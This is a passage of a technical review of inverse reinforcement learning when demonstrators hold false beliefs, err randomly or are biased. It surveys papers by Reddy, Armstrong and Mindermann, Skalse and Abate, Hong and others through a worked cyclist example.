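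The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner has access to the dynamics of each environment, and that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known amount of randomness. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, a policy trained on the learned reward in an environment $P$ then falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right) + O\bigl(g_\perp(P)\,B^2\bigr)$$

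The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate (the tilde hides logarithmic factors). $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in the reward weights that the available environments together reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that allows for noise in the demonstrations. The second term measures how much $P$ depends on parts of the reward that none of those environments reveals, and $B$ limits the size of the weights. This term is zero for environments in the set, but for a new one it can stay positive however many demonstrations the learner collects. The guarantee holds if the initial round-robin phase uses no more than half the rounds and $m$ isn't too large.

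In simulations with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 very unequal training environments, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations and tested what it had learned on 1,000 new environments. The worst-case loss was 0.126 for active selection without the round-robin phase, 0.136 with it and 0.196 for round-robin alone. With demonstrations from a single environment, the loss was 0.200 for behavioural cloning and 0.244 for standard IRL, so copying the expert transferred better than inferring a reward. The methods ranked in the same order when the training environments were more evenly spread.

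In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as round-robin did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An expert with nothing to gain moves at random, which shows that all the squares she can reach are worth the same to her.

The simulated experts in these tests made no mistakes beyond the randomness the learner already knew about. An appendix proves that if the expert is slightly wrong about the task, the bound gains a term proportional to $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, the most that the expert herself loses in any available environment. More demonstrations don't reduce this term. If her only fault is being more random or less random than the learner assumes, this loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch does little harm.

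"Slightly" here means that the expert behaves exactly as if she were pursuing another reward, the same one in every environment, and that this reward is very close to the real one. With the settings used in the experiments, the relevant weights can differ by only about 0.000005 under the formula, while the whole weight vector can have a length of up to 1. The condition is probably stricter than necessary, but the proof doesn't show that the method tolerates ordinary human error.

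It doesn't cover the cyclist's belief about gravel either. If she is given solid tyres, she will ride on the gravel, which she wouldn't do if she disliked gravel for its own sake. So a well-chosen change of environment can expose her mistake. But the method fits rewards whose features are gravel and water, and no single reward of that kind explains her behaviour on both sets of tyres, because the gravel is harmless to both. To explain the difference, a learner has to represent what she thinks the gravel does.

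## Demonstrators who are wrong about how their controls work

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who steer a machine badly because they misunderstand its controls. Its learner represents what each person believes the controls do. In the model, the person picks actions that would work well if those beliefs were correct.

The icy paths show what happens when a learner leaves this out. The right path still ends in the water on 10% of rides and the left path on 30%, but the cyclist now has them the wrong way round. She dislikes water as much as before, with a weight of −10.99, so she goes left on 90% of rides and gets wet on 28%. An analyst who has measured the ice perfectly sees a woman who picks the wetter path nine times in ten. The causal model then gives a weight of +10.99, whether the analyst fits her choices or her water count. The analyst's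 transition model contains no error, but it isn't the one she used to decide. (*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) lists theorems on how far a wrong model of the demonstrator can distort the reward.)

### Tasks with a known reward

Her rides to work can't reveal the mistake by themselves. Let $D$ be how much drier she believes the left path to be, meaning the chance of water she expects on the right minus the chance she expects on the left. In the causal model,

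$$\ln\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = -wD$$

She goes left nine times in ten, so $-wD$ must be ln 9, or about 2.20. As before, we can't separate the weight from her beliefs using her choices alone.

Reddy and colleagues separate the two factors by first watching the person do tasks whose reward the analyst already knows. Suppose the cyclist steers a remote-controlled bicycle down the same two paths, for a prize that shrinks by 5 units if the bicycle gets wet. She sends it left on 73% of runs. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, $5D = 1$ and $D = 0.2$. The analyst can then use this value of $D$ with the data from the cyclist's own rides to find the correct weight of −10.99.

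With many states and many steps, the believed transition model $p_A$ takes the place of $D$. If $R_i$ is the known reward of task $i$, the method looks for the $p_A$ that maximises

$$\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}\ln\pi_i(a\mid s), \qquad \pi_i(a\mid s)=e^{Q_i(s,a)-V_i(s)}$$

$$\text{where}\quad Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p_A(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\bigr]$$

This sum leaves out the recorded next states because they show how the machine works, while the method is meant to infer what the user expected the machine to do. Solving the planning equation again for every guess at $p_A$ would be slow, so the program adjusts $p_A$ and the action values together and adds a penalty wherever they violate the equation.

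An error in the "known" reward carries over to the unknown one. If the cyclist also hates soaking somebody else's bicycle, and this lowers her reward by another 5 units, she will send it left on 88% of runs. An analyst who still assumes 5 units will conclude that $D$ is 0.4, and will then estimate her dislike of water at half its real strength. In principle the method can run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

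One known task is often not enough either. If a user always heads for the same target, their actions can be explained by a belief that whatever key they pressed would take them straight there. With several targets, the inferred belief about what a key does in a given place has to be the same whichever target the user is after, which rules out most such explanations. Reddy and colleagues also tried allowing the user to expect only results that some real action could produce from the same state. Under this restriction, the user can still confuse two keys but can't expect to jump straight to a distant target.

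### Two transition models in one calculation

The usual algorithm uses its transition model twice, once backwards to value the actions and once forwards to count the puddles. When the expert is wrong about how the controls work, these two steps need different models.

The weight is +10.99 if both steps use the real ice. It is also +10.99 if both steps use the cyclist's beliefs, because if those beliefs were true, only someone who went right on 90% of rides would get wet on 28%, and that person would have to like water. If the backward step uses her beliefs and the forward step uses the real ice, the weight is −10.99. The modelled cyclist then goes left on 90% of rides and gets wet on 28%, as the real one does.

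The analyst also needs the real model to recognise slips. On the left path, the ice normally causes 30 wet rides in 100. An analyst who used the cyclist's estimate of 10% would see far too many wet rides to attribute to chance, and might conclude that she was steering into the water.

Once the analyst has both models, a machine can outperform the person it learned from. If it maximises her real reward under the real dynamics, it takes the right path every time and gets wet on 10% of rides instead of 28%.

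### Scrambled keys and missing inertia

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users before they tried it on people. The first simulated user moves around a seven-by-seven grid with four keys, each of which moves it one square in a fixed direction. There are 49 tasks, each with a different square as the target. The researchers scrambled the user's beliefs about which key does what, in the same way everywhere or differently from square to square. The method recovered the user's beliefs about the keys more accurately as the number of known tasks grew, and much more accurately when the scrambling was the same across the grid.

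In a second simulation, the user pushes a point towards a target with the arrow keys. The keys control acceleration, but this user acts as if they set the speed directly and as if inertia didn't exist, so the point swings back and forth around the target or flies out of bounds. The experimenters took the idea from a study in which people's intuitions about projectiles were closer to medieval impetus theory than to Newtonian mechanics. The method correctly inferred both mistakes.

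Only one experiment tested whether an unknown reward could be recovered. It used the grid and a simulated user whose keys were scrambled the same way everywhere. The experimenters compared standard maximum causal entropy IRL, which assumed the user believed the real dynamics, with a corrected version that used the learned beliefs. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and measured how much of the true reward it collected, over ten random tasks with ten runs each. The standard version failed to learn the rewards, while the corrected one learned them accurately.

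A third method in the comparison, a variant of the algorithm by Herman, Gindele and colleagues, estimated the reward and the beliefs together. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues point out that, in practice, the original algorithm constrains the expert's beliefs to match the real dynamics.

These simulated users satisfied the method's assumptions, since each held one fixed false belief and otherwise acted almost optimally. Few analysts will have as much data on one person as the two belief-learning experiments used, which was 1,000 demonstrations for each known task, or 49,000 with all 49 tasks.

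### Twelve people land a spacecraft

The study with human users tested whether the learned beliefs could help people control a machine. Nine men and three women (average age 24) played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places. After a short practice, each person played 45 games with assistance and 45 without, and the experimenters varied which came first.

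To infer what players believed about the game's physics, the program drew 100 random settings and looked for those that made the recorded play closest to optimal. The game's speed mattered far more than the other settings, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. Players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed into the ground.

For each key press, the assistant then computed where the press would have taken the craft in the slower game, and executed whichever real action came closest to that result. It did this without using any information about where the player wanted to land. Players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with its help (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

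This is good evidence that the fitted model was useful, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help anybody. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would probably also have looked more competent in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The study didn't infer any rewards, so the evidence that the method recovers what a mistaken person wants comes entirely from the simulated grid.

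### A reward for pushing against the wall

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example of how a person's false belief can end up in the inferred reward. A person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. The person thinks a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right, but there is a wall. The data in this example are the person's choices between pairs of short recordings, not demonstrations.

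In a small example, a person moves along a row of five squares to reach treasure in square 5, and each step gives a reward of −1. The person mistakenly believes that stepping left from square 1 leads straight to the treasure. The table shows how many steps to the treasure the person expects after each first move, and how much worse that move is than the best one. The negative of this difference is the move's *advantage*.

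| Square | Expected steps, left first | Expected steps, right first | Advantage of left | Advantage of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

One existing model of human choice assumes that people prefer the recording whose actions have the higher total advantage. A learner using this model can recover the last two columns from enough choices. It then looks for a reward that would produce these advantages on the real grid, and the advantages themselves would do so. Under this reward, pushing against the wall in square 1 scores 0 at every step, while walking from there to the treasure scores −3 in total. A machine that maximises this reward and has a correct model of the wall will stand in square 1 and push. Under the person's real reward, it loses 1 unit with every push and never reaches the treasure.

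Demonstrations can lead to the same result. Rawat and Rust note that in the causal model, the logarithm of an action's probability equals its advantage, up to a scale factor. They also note that an analyst who uses this logarithm as the reward will always fit the behaviour perfectly. A demonstrator who believed in the wrap-around would therefore also seem to value the wall. The second safeguard in the scrambled-key experiments wouldn't help. No real action takes the robot from square 1 to square 5, so the safeguard would rule out the belief that explains the behaviour.

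Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to assume that people score a recording by its rewards plus the value they expect from its last state:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The learner fits $r$ and $V$ separately, and $V$ can be as mistaken as the person is. In the row of squares, the person thinks that square 1 is one step from the treasure, so its value is −1. A recording with one push against the wall scores −1 − 1 = −2, and a recording with two pushes scores −3. The person prefers the first, which tells the learner that pushing is a cost. The false belief only raises the value of square 1. (Someone who watched the robot hit the wall might well stop believing in the wrap-around, but the model keeps beliefs fixed.)

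Two simulated people on a five-by-five grid had the same goal, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both recordings in a pair ended in the same state, because the expected values then cancel.

The remedy works only if people score recordings this way. If they compare advantages based on a false belief, none of the three choice models that Marklund and Van Roy consider will recover the right reward. The remedy also relies on people reacting to recorded outcomes, whereas demonstrations provide only their actions. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may take stronger assumptions when only demonstrations are available.

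### A correct expert in a different environment

An expert can also understand the dynamics correctly while the learner has to act under different ones, for example when a self-driving car learns from recordings made in another model of car. Viano and colleagues bound the performance lost to this mismatch.

They illustrate the loss with a single choice. One action leads to a good state worth 1 per step, and the other leads to a bad state worth −1 per step. In the expert's environment, the good action sometimes fails, say 10% of the time, and leads to the bad state instead. The expert always chooses the good action, so it ends up in the bad state on 10% of runs. In the learner's environment the good action never fails, so the learner has to choose the bad action 10% of the time to reach each state as often as the expert does.

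With a discount factor of 0.9, this imitation of the expert's slips loses 1.8 units out of a possible 9. Viano and colleagues use this example to argue that their bound is tight. The loss does grow in proportion to the mismatch, but the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss.

The robust method adds an imaginary opponent, which takes over a fixed share of the learner's moves and always makes the worst possible one. The learner adjusts its reward weights until their combined behaviour matches the expert's record. If the opponent controls 10% of the moves in the example, it produces all the bad outcomes, so the learner's own policy can choose the good action every time and the loss falls to zero.

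In general, the robust method has a looser guarantee than the standard one, and the analyst has to choose the opponent's share. Too small a share leaves much of the original loss, while too large a share makes the learner overcautious. Viano and colleagues tested the method in five simulated grid environments, where the expert's moves went wrong up to 20% of the time. It beat the standard method when the expert's environment was much noisier than the learner's, and sometimes did slightly worse when it wasn't. The main comparison used the best of four settings for the opponent, but an analyst wouldn't know in advance which setting was best.

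The opponent can't correct the cyclist's confusion about the two paths. To account for the difference between her beliefs and the real ice, it would need to control 20% of her rides. Even if it sent her left on all of those, a rider who disliked water would choose left on less than half of the rest, and so would go left on less than 60% of rides overall. The cyclist goes left on 90%, so the method would still conclude that she likes water.

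### Fixing the beliefs or fixing the reward

Rawat and Rust's review, published in August 2026, explains why an analyst always has to make some assumptions. Even when the user's beliefs are known, behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, and unknown beliefs leave far more undetermined. In the seven-by-seven grid with four keys, a complete record of the user's policy provides 147 independent numbers, while an unrestricted table of beliefs about the keys has 9,408, not counting the unknown rewards.

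Economists usually fix the beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. An analyst can then estimate those probabilities from data and infer the reward. The alternative is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs, as Reddy and colleagues do in their first stage. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong. The study assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and infers how the server believes the direction of each serve affects the chance of winning. It also has to restrict the form those beliefs can take. It concludes that distorted beliefs explain why professionals serve suboptimally.

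Many IRL methods assume rational expectations without stating it. Rawat and Rust point out that even methods that need no transition model make this assumption, because they use recorded transitions in place of the expert's expectations. Baseline trajectories have the same problem. Riders who toss a coin get wet on 20% of rides and the confused cyclist gets wet on 28%, so relative entropy IRL would give her a weight of +0.44 on water. More baseline rides would make this figure more precise, but its sign would still be wrong.

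Even the tennis result depends on the assumption that players serve as well as their beliefs allow. Rawat and Rust note that there is still little work on how to tell whether people choose badly because of false beliefs or because they can't work out the best action.

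## Demonstrators whose choices are random or biased

Suppose that the cyclist and the analyst both know exactly how slippery the two icy paths are. She still takes the left path, the wetter one, on 10% of her rides. The earlier weight of −10.99 on water depends on an assumption about why she does this.

### Three explanations of the same left turns

The causal model treats her left turns as errors that she makes less often the more value they lose. For a single choice, it is the same as *Boltzmann rationality*, a standard model of human error in IRL, in which the probability of an action with value $Q$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option, and the earlier calculation set it to 1.

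Perhaps, though, she always prefers the drier path but pays no attention on one ride in five, and then takes either path with equal probability. She still takes the drier path on 80% + 10% = 90% of rides. She would make these errors equally often however much she minded the water, so any negative weight on water fits her choices.

Or she may like water but be bad at getting it. If she tends to pick the option that is worse for her, and does so more reliably when more is at stake, the odds of her going right are $e^{0.2w}$ and the weight $w$ is +10.99.

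| How she errs | Weight on water | Predicted right turns now | Predicted right turns if half of all left-hand rides were wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less often when errors cost more | −10.99 | 90% | 98.8% |
| At random on one ride in five | Any negative number | 90% | 90% |
| By tending to choose the worse option | +10.99 | 90% | 98.8% |

The last column suggests a test. If the left path became wetter and she still went right on only 90% of rides, inattention would be the better explanation. But no change to the paths can distinguish the first row from the third, because reversing both her taste and her skill leaves every prediction the same.

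The machine's choice of path depends on which row is correct. Suppose it can again take a third path that is always dry but carries a penalty of 1 unit. With a weight of −10.99 it takes that path, and with +10.99 it goes left. If the demonstrator was merely inattentive, a weight of −5 fits her choices as well as −10.99 does, and with −5 the machine would stay on the icy right path.

Errors can be useful to an analyst who knows how they arise. A rider who never went left would reveal only that she dislikes water, whereas Boltzmann errors would also reveal how much. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with a hole in the ground and two rewards of unknown size. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so her route doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

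### Goals, errors and the shortest explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem in the table arises for any behaviour. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. To prove this, they pick a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

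The theorem assumes that the analyst already knows the person's whole policy, so more recordings wouldn't help. Watching her in several environments, which can resolve the ambiguity about potentials, doesn't necessarily help either.

A machine can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible under some reward. For example, if the weight on water might be −10.99 or +10.99, a machine that always takes the wrong path loses 2.20 units per ride, while one that tosses a coin loses 1.10 on average, whichever weight is correct.

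When many explanations fit the data, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple. In one, the person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour whatever the reward is. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward.

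The shortest program for either absurd explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the true one. Adding one line to the true explanation's program applies the planner to the reward, which produces the person's behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into either absurd explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann think some false accounts of a person's preferences and biases are shorter than the true one, but they call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. One argument uses an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people would need a lot of information to specify how much of each price was a mistake.

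The explanation with everything reversed doesn't depend on the conjecture. "Likes water and chooses badly" takes about as long to write as "dislikes water and chooses well", so simplicity can't rule out a reward exactly opposite to the real one. (These arguments need a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language that writes the true explanation as a single character, but only by knowing the explanation first.)

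Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. They also point out that people constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree in these judgments, so people must already share some normative assumptions. In the cyclist's case, assuming that she usually does what is better for her is enough to rule out +10.99, but it isn't enough to distinguish Boltzmann errors from inattention.

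### The student who missed a deadline

One option is to assume a particular bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) show how this can go wrong in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The likely explanation is the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An analyst who assumed instead that the student overvalues the near future might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that inference could delete the unfinished paper so that the student could write it again.

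Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the inferred preferences are right. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), begin by noting that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, but offers less assurance about quantities that nobody observes, such as preferences. All three rows of the cyclist's table predict her recorded rides perfectly, so all three would also pass a test on more rides over the same paths.

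Steinhardt and Evans add that an analyst can misdescribe other parts of the problem, and they worry particularly about short recordings. A recording of one week of the student's evenings, for example, shows a lot of writing but no deadline. A complete record of the student's policy would remove this difficulty, but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Learning the bias from data

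Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different tasks. It is also insufficient, since someone who always minimises her reward plans consistently too. They therefore added a second assumption and tested two versions of it.

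In one version, the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks. It trains a neural network to predict the person's behaviour from those rewards, then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards in the other tasks until the predictions match the person's behaviour. Reddy and colleagues used known rewards in the same way to infer people's false beliefs about controls, but this network can also represent other kinds of bias.

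The other version works without known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and its reward estimates together to fit the person's behaviour.

The people in the tests were simulated. They moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. One was optimal, and five had a bias:

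- Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. One of them didn't foresee being tempted by a small reward on the way to a larger one, while the other planned a detour to avoid it.
- One looked only a few steps ahead.
- One was overconfident that moves would go as planned, and another was underconfident.

The experimenters also made a version of each of the six demonstrators with added Boltzmann noise. Every method received 8,000 demonstrated policies. The score was the true reward that an optimal planner collected when it optimized the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table averages the paper's results separately for demonstrators with and without noise.

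| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning calculation | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either standard model. Starting from a competent planner was essential. Without that step, the version with no known rewards scored 2.6%, about what one would expect if the learner had no information about whether the person was seeking or avoiding rewards.

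Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed. Their network only approximates planning, and when the demonstrator was optimal, an exact calculation scored 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. They concluded that the approximation hurt performance more than learning the biases helped.

Their other results complicate this conclusion. The exact calculation beat both learned planners for all six demonstrators without noise, although it had no information about the biases. But when the optimal demonstrator became noisy, the exact calculation's score fell from 98% to 9%. The network that assumes optimal behaviour showed almost the same pattern of failures, so the exact calculation probably also assumed very few random errors, a problem that a better planner alone would not have solved.

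The tests may also have understated the effect of systematic biases. The network that assumed optimal behaviour scored between 83% and 88% for every demonstrator without noise, biased or not. Shah and colleagues suggest that the network only needed to see where the demonstrator ended up, because a machine can do nearly as well as possible by going to the best square and staying there. A bias that changed the destination would be harder to handle. They didn't test any of this on real people.

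### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right. Two groups have asked whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward, and their answers appear to conflict.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. They remove the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking, such as potentials, then scale what is left to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. A score of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means the rankings are opposite. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treated rewards as either equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish slight errors from serious ones.

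Their first negative result is that two almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. In the icy paths example, the cyclist goes right on 50.05% of rides with a weight of −0.01 and on 49.95% with a weight of +0.01. These rewards are exact opposites, so their distance is 1, but an analyst would need millions of rides to tell them apart.

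The theorem also covers rewards of a fixed overall size, because most of that size can consist of parts that have no effect on behaviour. This responds to the objection that a rider with such a small weight hardly cares about water.

The second result concerns the discount factor, which measures how much less a person values a reward one step later. Suppose the left path now starts with a climb worth −102 and leads, one step later, to a view worth 200, while the right path is worth 0. The cyclist's discount factor is 0.5, so when she decides, the view is worth 100 and the left path is worth −2 in total. Under the causal model, she goes right on 88% of rides.

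Suppose an analyst knows that the view is worth 200 but thinks the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.48. By this estimate, the view is worth 96 to the demonstrator when she decides, so the analyst concludes that the climb is worth −98. A machine that combines this figure with the correct discount factor of 0.5 values the left path at −98 + 100 = +2, and goes left. If the climb were worth −10,002 and the view 20,000, an estimated discount factor of 0.4998 would cause the same reversal.

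Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any error in the discount factor, however small. For each such error, the model can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the real one. (They describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal. By their formula, the angle between them is 60 degrees.)

The same holds for any error in the transition model, because large rewards for different outcomes can also cancel. For example, rewards of 100 for a dry ride and −900 for a wet one average 0 when 10% of rides are wet, but −10 when 11% are. In the example of the icy paths, it took a large error to reverse the sign of the weight, but in principle a tiny one is enough.

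A wrong value of $\beta$ only multiplies all the inferred weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It still matters if the analyst adds a figure from elsewhere, such as the 1 unit for the long dry path.

### When the error stays proportionate

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also begins with a negative result. If actions can vary continuously, for any data set there is a possible demonstrator who is almost identical to the analyst's model but whose real reward is very far from the inferred one.

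In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the only action the analyst happens to record is 1. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, except that if her reward favours numbers near 0, she hugely overestimates the value of actions in a tiny interval around 1. The analyst therefore infers the opposite of what she wants. Hong and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

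They then prove a positive result under two conditions. The data must determine a single best-fitting reward. Both the real behaviour and the model must also be *strongly log-concave* in the reward weights, which means roughly that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere, by at least some amount $c$, as the weights change. With $\theta^*$ for the real weights and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, the average error then satisfies

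$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\times\text{(average divergence between the real policy and the model's)}$$

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits.

The icy paths satisfy the conditions if the analyst knows that the weight lies between, say, −15 and 15. Suppose the real weight is −10.99, but a slight bias makes the cyclist go right on 89% of rides instead of 90%. The analyst infers −10.45, an error of about 0.5. The bound allows an error of about 0.8, so it is quite informative here.

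The conditions can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which "up" is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as the reward grows, which violates log-concavity.

They also bound the divergence caused by two particular biases. If the demonstrator has false beliefs about the dynamics, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total error in her probabilities for any action, the divergence is at most

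$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is similarly proportional to the error. These formulas are too loose to use as forecasts. In the grids that Hong and colleagues tested, there were five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, so the multiplier is 100,000.

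The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formulas. In three grids, a simulated demonstrator could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, a value the analyst had to infer. 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about the future. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the modelled policy and the demonstrator's real one. Hong and colleagues found the same in a version of Lunar Lander, both for simulated players who misjudged the thrusters and for players who were still learning.

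They then collected games from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The demonstrator was a single policy trained to imitate all ten. The analyst's model started as a near-optimal player, and as it became more like this policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. The sequence of models ends with the human policy itself, so the last models were almost certain to do well. A model can also improve in some ways while staying wrong in others, and the experiment didn't test that case. In all of these tests, the analyst had only one unknown number to infer.

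### Where the two papers disagree

Skalse and Abate object that the first condition fails in most real problems, where many rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. They call the second condition opaque and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. They also reject distance between weights as a measure, because weights of −0.01 and +0.01 are close together but have opposite effects.

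The example of the climb and the view shows how much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. If all the rewards are divided by 100, the climb is worth −1.02 and the view is worth 2. The cyclist now goes right on only 50.5% of rides, and the analyst with the wrong discount factor infers −0.98 for the climb. This is a small error of 0.04 by Hong and colleagues' measure, but by Skalse and Abate's it is as large as an error can be, because the inferred reward ranks the wrong path higher. The cyclist loses 0.02 units with each wrong turn, which is trivial if she has other concerns in the park but is all she stands to lose if she doesn't.

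The two approaches are closer to agreement with the original large rewards. Given the true rewards, a model with a discount factor of 0.48 predicts that she goes right on 99.8% of rides, but she actually goes right on 88%. The small error in the discount factor causes a sizeable error in predicted behaviour, so the positive theorem permits a large error in the reward. Hong and colleagues' formulas also include the size of the rewards as a factor, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorems on the discount factor and the transition model put no limit on that size.

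The theorems don't contradict each other. Skalse and Abate show that no guarantee covers every possible reward, but they don't show how often the bad cases occur. They suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the real reward isn't one of them. An analyst who infers one or two weights on well-chosen features has already done this, and can reasonably hope for the proportionate errors that Hong and colleagues found. Someone who lets a neural network assign any reward to any state has much less reason to hope for them.

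The disagreement is about which of these situations is typical of human preferences. Hong and colleagues take their results as a reason to keep improving models of people. Skalse and Abate's longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models caused large errors and better models reduced them. These experiments support Hong and colleagues' advice, but they don't show when a model is good enough.

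### Discounting a few bad recordings

Some errors are rare enough for an algorithm to find them. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, consider data in which most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong. They give each recorded action $k$ its own reliability $\alpha_k$, between 0 and 1, in place of a single $\beta$ for the whole data set:

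$$P(a_k\mid s_k) \propto e^{\alpha_k Q(s_k,a_k)}$$

An action with a reliability near 0 counts as random and has almost no effect on the inferred reward.

Assuming lower reliability helps with the cyclist who sneezes beside a canal. Suppose falling in would leave her 20 units worse off. With full reliability, the model gives a swerve towards the water a probability of about one in 500 million, so after a single recorded swerve the analyst would have to conclude that she minds the canal much less. With a reliability of 0.1, the probability is 12%, so the algorithm can treat the swerve as an accident and leave the weight on the canal almost unchanged.

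The algorithm has to infer the reliabilities because nobody has labelled the bad actions. It starts with a guess at the reward and lowers the reliability of actions that look poor under it. It then estimates the reward again, giving those actions less influence, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. A long-tailed prior keeps most reliabilities close to 1 but allows a few to be very low, so the algorithm can almost ignore an extreme outlier. A Gaussian prior, which has a shorter tail, did worse in the tests.

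Zheng and colleagues tested their method in simulated grids where 10% of the trajectories were nearly random. It recovered the rewards more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL, which treats every demonstration as equally reliable, and it was also better at identifying the bad trajectories. They then tested it on more than 3,000 taxi journeys on about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. In the training data, 10% of the journeys were obvious detours or had no passenger, so the driver was probably looking for a fare instead of heading for a destination. The method predicted the routes of other taxis with passengers better than competing methods did, and it was better at picking out the empty taxis.

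The taxi test measures only predictions, because nobody knows the drivers' real preferences among roads. Steinhardt and Evans warn that predictions can be good even when the inferred preferences are wrong. Zheng and colleagues also tuned the prior carefully, and the method became worse at spotting empty taxis when the prior tolerated fewer large errors.

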